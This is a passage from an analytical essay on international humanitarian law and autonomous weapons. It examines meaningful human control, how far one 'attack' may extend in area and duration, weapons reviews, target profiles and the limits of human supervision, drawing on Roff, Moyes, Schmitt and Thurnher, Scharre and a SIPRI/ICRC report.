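Several states accepted the Protocol with declarations that bear on the size of an attack. The Dutch government's treaty database lists them under *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Germany declared in 1991 that commanders applying the rule of proportionality should assess the military advantage they expect from "the attack considered as a whole", and "not only" from single parts of it. Australia, France and the United Kingdom use nearly the same words. The British text is in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. Belgium refers to an attack "considered in its totality". Canada leaves out "only", which suggests that its commanders should not consider the advantage of the separate parts at all.

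These governments clearly think that an attack can have parts, and Roff and Moyes agree. But the declarations do not extend an attack to a campaign, because none of them specifies how large the attack as a whole may be. They also concern only military advantage. They do not mention adding up civilian harm, and they do not remove the duty to verify targets.

But the declarations make the size of an attack matter much more. If each strike on a tanker is a separate attack, the commander must weigh the ten deaths in the market against one tanker. If the three days are one attack, she may weigh the same deaths against stopping a division, which makes them much easier to justify.

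Canada and France also apply their declarations to Article 52(2), which defines a military objective. Under their reading, an object whose destruction brings little advantage by itself could still be a lawful target because of what its destruction adds to the whole attack. Canada, France and Germany also declare that a specific area of land can be a military objective, which makes sense for a mountain pass that an army needs to block. A state might try to use this position to justify an attack with a searching weapon, claiming that it had attacked the area and not whatever the weapon found there. The state would still have to show that the area itself met the conditions of Article 52(2), which would be difficult for a whole province.

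Other declarations concern what a commander has to know. Austria, Australia and Germany hold that her decision must be judged on the information available to her at the time. This is fair to someone who acts under pressure. But when a weapon searches a province, this rule could favour the commander who knows least, unless one also asks why she chose a weapon that left her so poorly informed. Canada and Belgium word the point more carefully. Canada refers to information "reasonably available", and Belgium to what it was feasible for the commander to obtain.

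### Schmitt and Thurnher's objection

Schmitt and Thurnher think the existing law is sufficient. They were responding in 2013 to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban, not to the joint paper, but their account is a serious challenge to that paper. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law, which binds the United States as well.

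Schmitt and Thurnher agree with Roff and Moyes that humans must make the judgments the law requires. They think an autonomous weapon only changes when humans make them. An officer or programmer can set a limit on civilian harm in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest, for example, that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to value an enemy tank at one civilian. The weapon estimates the likely harm from its sensor data and holds its fire if the estimate is above the limit. A similar threshold sets how much doubt about a target's identity is acceptable. The commander has to understand these settings, along with the weapon's range and blast radius, and decide whether they suit the place. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and she cannot change the setting, she must not launch the weapon.

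Schmitt and Thurnher call the order to launch the "decisive juncture" and write that the humans responsible must consider the harm likely from "the ensuing attacks", in the plural. One decision can therefore cover many attacks, which Roff and Moyes rule out. Schmitt and Thurnher can reach this result without stretching the word "attack". They could accept that each strike on a tank is a separate attack and that a human must judge each one, and still hold that she did so when she set the limits on Monday morning. The warning about expanding attacks therefore does not refute their position.

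Moyes objects that programming the judgment into the machine is "an abrogation of human legal agency" that breaches the case-by-case structure of the rules. This objection is too hasty, because the commander in Schmitt and Thurnher's account keeps her agency. She has chosen the values and the place, and she is responsible for the result.

The text of the Protocol supports better replies. An object must offer a military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and nobody can know days in advance what those circumstances will be. However, Article 57 requires only feasible steps to verify a target, and Canada and Germany understand "feasible" as what is practically possible, taking military considerations into account. If the enemy jammed her radio links, a commander could say that it was not feasible for a human to check each target. Roff and Moyes would presumably reply that she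 should have set narrower limits before launch.

The duty to cancel an attack is more awkward for Schmitt and Thurnher. Article 57(2)(b) does not contain the word "feasible", and its wording implies that a change in the situation can become apparent to someone, without specifying whom. Schmitt and Thurnher could leave the task to the weapon, whose programmed limits they describe as "shut-down criteria". France has declared that the duty requires only normal precautions, based on the information available to "the person taking the decision". France thereby narrows the duty, but also assumes that a person decides. Still, the duty cannot mean that a human must always be able to intervene, because artillery is lawful and nobody can call back a shell.

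Schmitt and Thurnher also doubt that human judgment during an attack protects people as well as its supporters assume. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack the ship. The ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing. This was a human decision about a single target at the tactical level, and it was disastrously wrong. The case weakens Moyes's further claim that more specific assessments protect civilians better, because people can still miss a danger that such assessments give them the opportunity to notice. It does not refute the legal argument, which concerns who must judge and not how well they do it.

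Schmitt and Thurnher argue that existing law already gives civilians a good deal of protection through the choice of weapon. A commander may not use an autonomous weapon that she expects to cause more civilian harm than an available human-controlled one, unless the human-controlled weapon would reduce the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk. They add that a ban could leave civilians worse off in cases where the autonomous weapon would have caused less harm. These points are sensible for a particular attack but harder to apply to a three-day search of a province, where the commander would have to compare two whole campaigns and could again overlook the market street.

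In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Schmitt and Thurnher write that military advantage generally requires "case-by-case determinations". For example, a strike on a command post that would kill five civilians brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. They also accept that a decision to use an autonomous weapon becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a human programmed it, because civilians' daily movements change. They would probably also call the three-day approval unreasonable, while Roff and Moyes would object that nobody had judged the attacks at all.

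Roff and Moyes's argument is weakest where it moves from "a human must judge each attack" to "a human must make a new decision before each attack". A commander might study ten radars one by one, then order a missile battery to destroy them in turn within the next half hour. She would have judged all ten attacks, and giving ten separate orders would add very little. The missiles are not autonomous weapons, since she chose every target, but the example shows that the law does not require a pause between attacks. Roff and Moyes's wording may allow her order, because the order names each attack. A new decision becomes necessary when the earlier judgment no longer fits the facts, and how soon that happens depends on the area, the duration and how quickly the surroundings change.

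Moyes writes that the law implies "certain boundaries" on independent machine operation, but he denies that it straightforwardly imposes a very narrow limit or that it is sufficient by itself. This modest claim is convincing, because a commander who approves strikes about which she knows almost nothing is hardly making the judgments that Articles 51, 52 and 57 describe. The stricter rule, which requires a human decision for every attack, is a reasonable way to protect those judgments, but states would have to adopt it because it does not follow directly from the Protocol.

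### Can weapons reviews do the job?

Several governments in Geneva suggested that national weapons reviews under Article 36 of the Protocol could deal with autonomous weapons. American policy requires two legal reviews of such a weapon, one before formal development and one before it enters service.

A review can find that a weapon is unlawful by nature, but Schmitt and Thurnher think this will very rarely happen with autonomous weapons. Reviewers consider the intended use, so a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants could pass if the military plans to use it only where there are no civilians and can confine it to that area. Reviewers generally do not assess proportionality because it depends on the situation in each attack.

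Moyes objects that a weapon under review may undermine the tests that reviewers apply, and he asks how the review can then remain meaningful. For example, reviewers might ask whether commanders can direct a new loitering weapon at a specific military objective. If their government already regards "all fuel tankers in the province" as one objective and a three-day search as one attack, the weapon passes. Its use then becomes a precedent, and the next reviewers start from these broader meanings of "objective" and "attack".

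In a separate briefing paper for the same April 2016 meeting, Article 36 added more practical objections. States had no common standard of human control for their reviewers to apply. They did not have to publish their reviews, and no international body supervised them. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process, and the review teams were largely lawyers, who might lack the expertise to assess a complex technical system. Article 36 also found little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. Because states keep so much secret, this lack of evidence only weakly supports the claim that reviews do not work, but it also gives other states no reason to rely on them. Article 36 wanted better reviews for all weapons but argued that they could not replace an international agreement on autonomous ones.

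Roff took a somewhat different view of the unit of analysis in a later essay, published in 2024. She writes that analysis at the level of the attack makes sense conceptually but "somewhat less sense practically" in a legal review. She argues that if a military can use a weapon discriminately and the weapon does not cause superfluous injury, the level of analysis "does not necessarily matter". She regards meaningful human control as involving more considerations than a legal review covers.

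She is right about whether a weapon is unlawful by nature. A loitering weapon that a crew can confine to one valley for ten minutes has at least one lawful use, so it passes that test no matter how large an attack is allowed to be. Moyes's worry about a loosened test hardly affects such a weapon. It matters more for a weapon that nobody can confine, because that weapon can't be used for a small, well-understood attack, and whether it passes depends on whether a very large attack is acceptable.

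A review may also attach conditions to a weapon's use, because Article 36 of the Protocol covers use that would be unlawful in only "some" circumstances. Reviewers could approve the loitering weapon for short searches of small areas but not for three days over a province. To choose those limits, they would need a view on how much one attack may include.

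## Why an attack must be bounded in time and space

Roff and Moyes argue that an attack must be limited in area and duration because a commander can judge it only if she can foresee roughly what it will do. She can foresee less when a weapon searches a larger area or for longer. They do not specify how many square kilometres or hours one attack may cover.

### What a commander can foresee

In his April 2016 background paper for Article 36, Moyes describes control over a weapon as a way of achieving what the commander intends. This requires the commander to know the intended outcome, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. Staff and sensors can supply much of this information, but it must eventually be combined into one informed judgement.

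A commander can learn about a weapon in advance through tests and training, but not about the place where it will be used, which differs from attack to attack. Engineers may tell her that a warhead strikes anything with the heat of a large diesel engine, but whether that means a tank or a tractor depends on what is in the field. Moyes therefore treats predictability mainly as a matter of how a weapon interacts with its surroundings, and only partly as a property of the technology.

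A commander's knowledge of the area where a weapon will operate depends on how large the area is and how long the weapon will be active there. She can send a reconnaissance drone over a single field a few minutes before she fires. But if the weapon will search a whole district until evening, the drone's pictures of the first village will be out of date before the weapon reaches the last one.

Moyes concludes that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer time of operation mean less control. The complexity must be equal because, as he accepts, a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area on land.

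Moyes gives two reasons why time matters. First, people and objects enter or leave an area in ways nobody could anticipate. A road that is empty at dawn may be full of farmers' lorries at eight. Second, the commander's intent may change after she has started the attack. Suppose she launches a weapon against vehicles in a valley at dawn, and at noon her superiors agree to a local ceasefire. The weapon will keep attacking vehicles. This problem would arise even if there were no civilians in the valley, and better sensors would not solve it. He thinks humans may need some way to stop a weapon that operates for a longer period.

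In the background paper, Moyes writes that greater area and time "necessarily" reduce control. In their joint paper, Roff and Moyes write more cautiously that a wider area and a longer period "will likely reduce" a commander's ability to predict outcomes. The cautious claim is better, because a commander who keeps an area under observation all day may know it better in the evening than she did at launch. Moyes's stronger claim is true only if her information does not change after launch, since any extra time or area can then only add things she has not foreseen.

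### The widening circle

Moyes gave a clearer version of his example of a group of fighting vehicles spread ever more widely in a lecture at MIT (*Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy*). A commander knows that enemy tanks are in a certain area of open country, away from any town, but cannot see exactly where. She fires several sensor-fused warheads into the area, where they search for the heat of an engine. As they approach, the warheads communicate and divide the tanks among themselves, and each one fires a focused jet of explosive force down onto its tank.

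Moyes has no great objection to this attack, because a human has chosen the group of tanks. He even sees an advantage over ordinary artillery, whose shells would affect much more of the surrounding area and put more people at risk.

Moyes then widens the area. The tanks are scattered over a region, and finally over the whole country, and the commander sends warheads against all of them in one attack. Moyes does not expect anyone to do this soon and offers it as a conceptual challenge. The warheads are as accurate as before and use the same heat profile. But the commander can no longer assess what will happen at each place a warhead strikes, so Moyes thinks there is no longer sufficient human control.

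He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2018 that people accept existing weapons of this kind because the area is relatively bounded and the force follows relatively soon after the commander's decision.

### A model of the risk

The simple model below illustrates how area and time combine. Its rates are made up, and Roff and Moyes do not propose any such model.

Suppose that a commander has checked an area and found no civilian object in it that matches the weapon's target profile. Let *r* be the rate at which such objects then appear, per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area of *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, the expected number of matching civilian objects is

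N = r × A × T

If they appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one appears during the search is 1 − e^(−N), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose *r* is 0.02 on land, which means one matching civilian vehicle in each square kilometre every fifty hours, and 0.0001 at sea.

| Place | Area | Duration | Expected number (N) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1 km² | 15 minutes | 0.005 | 0.5% |
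| Land | 10 km² | 2 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| Land | 50 km² | 4 hours | 4 | 98% |
| Sea | 500 km² | 4 hours | 0.2 | 18% |

From the first row to the third, the area grows by a factor of 50 and the duration by a factor of 16, so the expected number grows by a factor of 800. A commander used to short searches of small areas may not expect such a steep rise, since neither change looks enormous by itself.

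In practice she would not know *r*. Suppose the true rate on land is ten times what her staff told her. In the search of 10 square kilometres for two hours, the chance of at least one matching civilian object rises from 33% to 98%. In the search of one square kilometre for 15 minutes, it rises from 0.5% to about 5%. Tight bounds therefore protect civilians even when the commander's estimate is badly wrong, and such errors are common in war.

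Suppose the commander replaces the search of 50 square kilometres with fifty separate searches of one square kilometre, and makes a new decision before each one, after a fresh check. If each search lasts 15 minutes, N in the model falls from 4 to 0.25 and the chance from 98% to 22%. She covers the same ground, but her information is never more than 15 minutes old.

The model leaves out civilians who are standing next to a genuine target, as in the case of the fuel tanker in the market street, and objects that the commander's first check missed. It overstates the danger of long searches because it assumes that the weapon detects everything that appears, although a real sensor may cover only a small part of a large area at any moment. It also doesn't account for the fact that civilian vehicles tend to arrive in groups, such as a convoy of refugees. For the same expected number of vehicles,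 grouping makes it less likely that any will appear but worse if they do. Finally, the model doesn't include a human who watches the search and can stop it, or the possibility that the commander changes her mind.

### One minute or eight hours

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon before joining CNAS. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he describes a missile fired at a tank, with a radar seeker that finds the tank again after it has moved. If the missile can search only a one-kilometre area for one minute, Scharre says, the human still controls what it strikes. If it can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres, it is "a completely different kind of weapon system". He compares the first to a police dog sent after a suspect, and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets.

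If Scharre's distances mean square kilometres, area multiplied by time is 480,000 times greater for the second missile than for the first. Almost everyone would draw a line somewhere between the two, but Scharre admits that he does not know where. He asks whether the limit for loitering should be one minute, two, ten or twenty. The answer depends on the target, the environment and how cluttered it is, so tanks in a city would need a different limit from warships on the high seas. He had faced this problem at the Pentagon, where he and his colleagues tried to turn the principle that humans should decide on targets into instructions for engineers. They had to ask how long a weapon may loiter over an area and how large its sensor's field of view may be.

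Roff reaches a similar position by criticizing the usual vocabulary. People often say that a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person's approval, "on the loop" if a person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" otherwise. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff objects that nobody knows how big the loop is. It may be the few seconds between pulling a trigger and hitting a target, or the whole targeting process of NATO or the United States, in which many people set goals, vet targets and choose weapons. In the second sense a human is always in the loop, because no officer is going to open a hangar and find that the aircraft has gone to war by itself. Roff says that the British Ministry of Defence calls this the "empty hangar problem".

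Roff would rather ask what task a human hands over to the machine, how large the task is, and how much information and control the human has before deploying it. If a lot of time and distance separate the decision to deploy a weapon from its use of force, more can change on the ground. The human can also more easily claim afterwards that they did not know or intend what happened, and then perhaps nobody is responsible.

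Roff's question is more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop, because it distinguishes between weapons that the loop vocabulary groups together. Two weapons may both have a human "out of the loop" after launch, even though one flies for forty seconds to a field that the crew has just observed and the other patrols a province until its fuel runs out. In the same interview, Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also says the clear problem lies with systems that range over many miles and many days and select targets by themselves.

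Roff adds that a single weapon with a limited payload and no means of reloading can do only so much harm, however long it searches, whereas a network of weapons can do much more. Limits on area and duration do not account for this difference, so a limit on the number of strikes would be a sensible addition.

### A ship's gun, a landmine and three searching weapons

Many warships carry a close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles. Once a crew member switches it on, its radar scans the sky and the gun fires at fast objects approaching the ship. No human chooses the individual missile. Moyes still thinks humans keep a reasonable amount of control. The crew knows what the gun responds to, the sky is fairly uncluttered, and the gun's operators are on board and can switch it off. In the model's terms, *r* is very low and the operators are there to end *T*.

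In the lecture, Moyes says that one of these systems accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner. This is misleading if he means the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew themselves decided to fire. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, presents the case as an example of operators who trusted an automated system, the ship's Aegis Combat System, too little.

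A landmine is close to the opposite case. Moyes describes it as a very simple autonomous system: a person steps on a plate, the pressure exceeds a set value, and the mine explodes, with no other human involved. The area is tiny and fixed, but the mine may stay active for years after the soldiers who laid it have left. At the land rate used above, a one-hectare minefield that stays active for ten years has an N of about 17.5, more than four times that of the largest search in the table. A small area is therefore not enough when nobody limits the time. Armies tried to make up for this with fences and warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues say these proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. A treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

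The Harpy, the Israeli weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar, is harder to judge. Its profile is fairly good, since a radar signal is easier to identify accurately than a combatant without a uniform. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Scharre points out that the Harpy does not target people, but that someone standing next to the radar will probably die. The model leaves out this kind of harm, and a long flight over a wide area makes it hard to foresee. A crew that sends a Harpy over an uninhabited stretch of coast for twenty minutes could probably meet Roff and Moyes's standard. The crew could hardly meet it if the weapon circled for hours over a region with towns, unless somebody kept watching and could call it off.

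When Scharre spoke in 2018, there was little combat experience to learn from. As far as he knew, nobody had used the Harpy in combat in its fully autonomous mode. Azerbaijan appears to have used the Harpy's successor, the Harop, against a bus full of fighters in Nagorno-Karabakh, but a bus emits no radar signal, so Scharre thinks a human probably directed the strike. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the makers of most loitering munitions intended them to operate under human supervision.

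Scharre's best example is the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy had in service in the 1980s. A patrol aircraft would find a Soviet warship and radio its position to a destroyer, which would launch the missile from beyond the horizon. By the time the missile arrived, the Soviet ship would have moved, so the missile would fly a search pattern over the "area of uncertainty" where the ship might be.

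In this case, the area depends on the delay. A ship that can sail at 50 kilometres per hour may be anywhere in a circle of about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour, and of nearly 8,000 after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. A commander who wants to keep the area small therefore has to act quickly on her information, so the bounds on time and space, which Roff and Moyes treat separately, partly overlap.

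The Tomahawk was not good at telling one kind of ship from another, and officers worried that it might strike the wrong vessel or find nothing and go to waste. The navy never used it in combat and eventually withdrew it. Scharre says he is partly guessing at why. Asaro recalls that a Harpoon missile in an American test in the 1980s locked on to a merchant vessel and killed people aboard, so the worry about hitting the wrong ship was realistic, and *r* is not zero even at sea.

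Scharre expects the fear of wasting a weapon to matter less in future, because a drone that finds no target can fly home. If he is right, militaries will lose one of their practical reasons for keeping searches short.

### What the weapon treats as a target

Limits on an attack's area and duration determine where and when a weapon may strike, but not what it may strike, so Article 36's later papers focus on target profiles. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy in weapons*, adds that operators rely on a weapon's profile to understand what the weapon can do.

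A profile is always a substitute for the commander's intended target. In a podcast, Article 36 calls it a simplification of reality, because a machine does not recognise a person as a person. A landmine uses weight as its profile of an enemy soldier, and Moyes considers weight a very poor basis for deciding that someone is a target. Heat is better, but an ambulance's engine may be similar enough to a tank's to match the same profile.

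In the model, a better profile lowers *r*. If engineers add a second test that excludes nine out of ten civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one matching civilian object in the search of 50 square kilometres for four hours falls from 98% to 33%, the same as in the search of 10 square kilometres for two hours with the cruder profile. To some extent, then, a military that uses a narrower profile can search a larger area or search for longer without raising this chance.

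But the exchange has limits, because an object's legal status does not depend on its shape. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, from those that become military through their use, such as a bridge. A profile can describe the first group quite well. It may also describe the bridge perfectly, but it cannot show whether the enemy still uses it. Somebody has to know the situation at the time to judge such targets, so the search must still be short even when the profile is precise.

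Article 36 also used target profiles to avoid the old argument about what autonomy is. Article 36 (2020) proposed regulating every system that, after activation, matches sensor data to a target profile and applies force. In *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), Article 36 asks which parameters people must understand and manage to have control. A commander can answer this for a particular weapon without a theory of autonomy. She has to manage what it searches for, where and for how long.

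No limits on area or duration would make target profiles of people acceptable to Article 36. In a policy note, Article 36 (2019) argued for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, while stressing that this would not deal with all the other concerns. This demand goes further than the joint paper of 2016. It also rests on a different kind of reason, since someone who objects to a machine identifying human beings as targets would still object if it did so in a very small area for a very short time.

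### The controls proposed by SIPRI and the ICRC

In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC brought experts to Stockholm, Moyes among them, and asked them to work through fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The organisers varied the target profile, the sensors, the loitering time and the presence of civilians, and looked at which controls each case would need. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single combination suits every attack. They sorted the available controls into three groups:

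- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, for example one that makes the weapon deactivate itself if it leaves its area.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and their property away from the weapon, through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, or by using the weapon only where there are none.
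- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon, veto its choices or switch it off.

Area and duration are only one part of the first group. The report's main lesson for Roff and Moyes's argument is that the parts depend on each other. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and better control of the surroundings. If the enemy can jam the radio link, supervision may fail during the attack, so the commander has to rely more on limits set before launch.

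Human supervision is probably not a good enough reason to drop the other limits and let a weapon search all day, even if the supervisor can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues point out that people are bad at monitoring machines that usually work. They stop paying attention, and when something goes wrong they may need too long to understand the situation. This is why the American Patriot air defence system was involved in two attacks on friendly forces in Iraq in 2003. Its commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Because attention declines with time, supervision becomes less reliable the longer a weapon searches.

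The report by Boulanin and colleagues also holds that an attack begins when an autonomous weapon is activated, because from that moment the weapon endangers anything in its area that matches its target profile. Some lawyers hold that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Counting from activation is better for Roff and Moyes's purposes, because on the other view a weapon could circle over a town for a week before any attack began, and a limit on the duration of attacks would not cover that week.

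Under the report's proposal, users should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and should exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The report does not propose a maximum area or number of hours, so the commander still faces the question that troubled Scharre.

### Is every limit arbitrary?

A limit on an attack can be justified even though any particular number is hard to defend. It would be strange to accept a two-hour search but not one that lasts a minute longer. Speed limits have the same problem, and few people think they should be abolished because of it.

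A better answer is to derive the limits from the model. Suppose that a military accepts at most a 5% chance that a matching civilian object appears during a search. At the land rate, this allows a search of 10 square kilometres for about 15 minutes. At the sea rate, it allows 500 square kilometres for about an hour. These limits follow from the rate for each place and the risk the military accepts, so they are not arbitrary. The 5% is a value judgement, and someone has to make it openly. A single limit for all places would be arbitrary, as Moyes's reference to environments of equal complexity already implies.

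A limit that changes with the terrain, the target and the commander's information is neither clear nor simple, and Scharre found that clear and simple rules survived best in past attempts to control weapons. An enemy also cannot observe which limit the commander has set. States may therefore want a few fixed maximums that no commander may exceed, with stricter limits for each attack. The fixed numbers would be somewhat arbitrary but easier to check.

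### Wide and empty, or small and crowded

A weapon that searches a large desert may endanger fewer civilians than one that searches a single city block. In the model, too, searching 500 square kilometres at sea is less dangerous than searching 10 on land. Moyes accepts this point, so it does not refute him. But it shows that area and duration are only rough measures of what ultimately matters, which is how much the commander knows about the places where force will be used.

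A rule that only required a commander to understand the area of an attack would be hard to enforce. After a disaster, she could say that she understood the district well, and an investigator would struggle to prove otherwise. But before launch, the military can record the area and time limit that she programmed into the weapon. A sensible rule would require both the understanding and the limits, because a commander could set a small area without ever having looked at it.

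A boundary does not make a weapon better at distinguishing military targets from civilian objects. If a tank and a school bus are in the same square kilometre and both match the weapon's target profile, it may strike either. The boundary helps only because the commander can find out beforehand whether a school bus is there. For that reason, Boulanin and colleagues think limits on the weapon's parameters will rarely be sufficient on their own.

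Scharre doubts geographic limits for another reason. Some lawyers have proposed a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons only outside populated areas, and he agrees with the campaigners who say that this would not hold in combat. He compares it to the Second World War, when both sides at first tried to avoid bombing cities. Then a German bomber strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler announced the Blitz. The example shows how easily one error can end a rule about places. It counts less against a limit that each commander sets for each attack, since that limit does not depend on the enemy's restraint. But it is a good reason to doubt that a treaty alone would keep such weapons out of towns.

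### The precise weapon and the unguided mortar

Roff objects to preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon. The same objection can be made to the whole argument for limiting an attack's area and duration, because such limits might forbid the weapon that would kill fewer civilians.

In many cases the limit allows the weapon that is likely to do less harm. Suppose a commander wants to destroy four tanks in a field. She can fire a mortar barrage, or warheads that search the field for thirty seconds and strike the tanks from above. The second attack is limited in time and space, she knows the field, and it will probably do less damage around the tanks. Roff and Moyes's standard allows it, and Moyes prefers such a weapon to artillery.

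Precision is also separate from autonomy. Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls the claim that autonomous weapons will be as accurate as guided munitions a "red herring", because an autonomous bomb may be either unguided or precise. If a precise weapon selects the wrong lorry, its precision only makes the driver's death more certain. A mortar is inaccurate, but its shell lands within a short time near a place that someone has chosen, whereas a weapon that searches a district for six hours can strike the wrong target anywhere in it.

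The objection is strongest when the only realistic alternative to a wide search is worse. Suppose the enemy has hidden rocket launchers across 200 square kilometres of farmland and fires them at a city every night, while jamming prevents remote supervision. A precise weapon that searches the farmland until morning might destroy most of the launchers and kill a few farmers. Shelling every suspected site would probably kill many more, and much of it would be unlawful. The commander could also search the farmland in small pieces, with a new check and order for each. This would be safer for the farmers but slower, and some launchers would fire again before she reached them.

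Roff and Moyes's standard favours the slower method, and people in the city may die because of it. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could reasonably reject the standard in this case if the wide search would kill only a few farmers. But the commander would have to estimate those deaths across 200 square kilometres of countryside that she cannot observe.

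## What control consists of before, during and after an attack

Limits on area and duration do not help a commander much if the weapon behaves in ways she did not expect, if her information is wrong, or if nobody can act in time. Roff and Moyes therefore divide human control into four key elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate
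- human action in good time, with the possibility of intervening later
- accountability to a certain standard

They derive the list of elements from human control over technology in general, so it would apply to a chemical plant as well as a missile. In his background paper for Article 36, Moyes writes that the elements contribute cumulatively to control, but also that each must be sufficient by its own test. These two claims are not quite consistent. If control is the sum of the elements, an excellent weapon could make up for poor information, which it could not do if each element had to pass its own test. The second reading fits the rest of the argument better, because the quality of a weapon gives a commander no information about what is next to the target.

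### Three layers of control

Roff and Moyes divide the elements of control into three layers that apply before, during and after hostilities. In her interview for the Future of Life Institute, Roff compares the layers to nested dolls. The first includes training, drills, communication links and weapons reviews. The second includes the rules of engagement and the commander's choice of weapon for a particular attack. The third consists of the bodies that hold people to account, such as military tribunals and the International Criminal Court.

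Control before and after an attack exists to support control during it. Suppose an army buys a well-tested weapon, trains its crews properly and has honest military courts. An officer then launches the weapon over a valley without finding out who lives there. The engineers could not have checked the valley, since they did not know where he would use the weapon, and a court can punish him only after the attack. Even a careful officer would lack control if the manual misdescribed what the weapon's sensor responds to. Good design makes control possible, and the prospect of punishment gives people a reason to take it seriously, but someone still has to exercise it over the attack.

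In 2016, Roff and Moyes found no agreement on what form of human control engineers should build into a weapon. They hoped for "responsible innovation", in which researchers take responsibility for the social effects of their work, and gave the example of biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. But they thought it might be unreasonable to expect this of weapons developers without an outside requirement. Military and commercial secrecy also limits the public discussion that could influence a design.

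In her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff writes that human control in this sense is "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". She means the structures people create to manage how war is fought. A combat aircraft that selects its own targets might therefore meet or fail the standard, depending on the rules for its use.

This is a good answer to people who want a human to fire every weapon directly. But every army has processes and rules, so a government could cite its doctrine and claim control over a weapon that nobody directs. Roff ruled this out in the 2016 interview for the Future of Life Institute. She said that a commander who fields a weapon that can go from attack to attack without checking back with her has in effect delegated her legal duty to a machine, which the law prohibits. Processes and rules therefore amount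 to control over an attack only if they lead a human to judge that attack. Roff's later essay emphasizes this condition much less, although her position depends on it.

### Predictable, reliable and transparent technology

Designers, manufacturers, testers and maintenance crews have to supply the first element, a predictable and reliable weapon. A weapon is predictable if it responds in expected ways under known conditions, and reliable if it rarely fails. Roff and Moyes also ask for "graceful degradation", meaning that a malfunction should not lead to catastrophe. For example, a weapon that loses its satellite signal while searching for a target should disarm itself, because otherwise it might search the wrong area.

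The transparency requirement is less clear. Moyes, writing for Article 36, asks only that practical users can understand how the technology works. The joint paper adds that it should be possible, if necessary, to interrogate the system about its goals and reasoning. A sensor-fused shell meets Moyes's requirement, since an officer can quickly learn that it strikes hot engines, but it can't be interrogated. The stronger requirement makes sense only for weapons whose behaviour is too complicated to explain in advance.

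This element can fail even when the machine works as designed. An interface that is clear to its engineers may confuse a tired soldier, so Roff and Moyes want designs for the practical user rather than "an ideal user in a lab".

It is also hard to say how reliable a weapon must be. If a weapon correctly ignores all 300 civilian vehicles that testers show it, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1% (three divided by the number of tests). If the true rate is 1% and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass through the search area, the weapon will match about ten of them to its target profile. If the area also contains ten tanks and the weapon recognises all of them, about half of the objects it treats as tanks will be civilian vehicles, even though it correctly ignores 99% of the civilian vehicles.

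The testers would need about 3,000 tests without an error to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. Even these would be informative only if the vehicles, weather and roads in the tests resembled those in the war.

### Learned target recognition

An engineer who writes a simple heat profile can tell the commander roughly what will match it. When developers instead train a neural network on many labelled images, nobody writes down the criteria it learns. Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, writes in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that people can specify the outcome they want from such a network but cannot necessarily understand how it produces that outcome.

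If the developers freeze the software after training, the network will usually give the same answer for the same image, so it is predictable in a narrow sense. But nobody can list in advance all the images it will get wrong. It might recognise tanks very well in summer but confuse them with snow-covered tractors in winter, and the testers would find this out only if they thought to test it with images of snow.

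Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the expert group in Geneva, calls for a new review when changes to a weapon's sensors or software affect how humans control it. It adds that machine learning might make a system's analysis unstable or uncertain. An army that retrained its target recognition every month would therefore need a review every month, which most states' small review teams could hardly manage.

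Software that explains its recommendations can still mislead people. In a non-military experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and chose again. In one group, participants whose first choice was wrong switched to a correct suggestion in 76.7% of cases. When their first choice was right and the suggestion was wrong, they still switched in 73.3% of cases, so the explanations hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Text explanations worked somewhat better for participants who had used AI before, who switched to correct suggestions in 51.1% of cases and to wrong ones in 36.9%.

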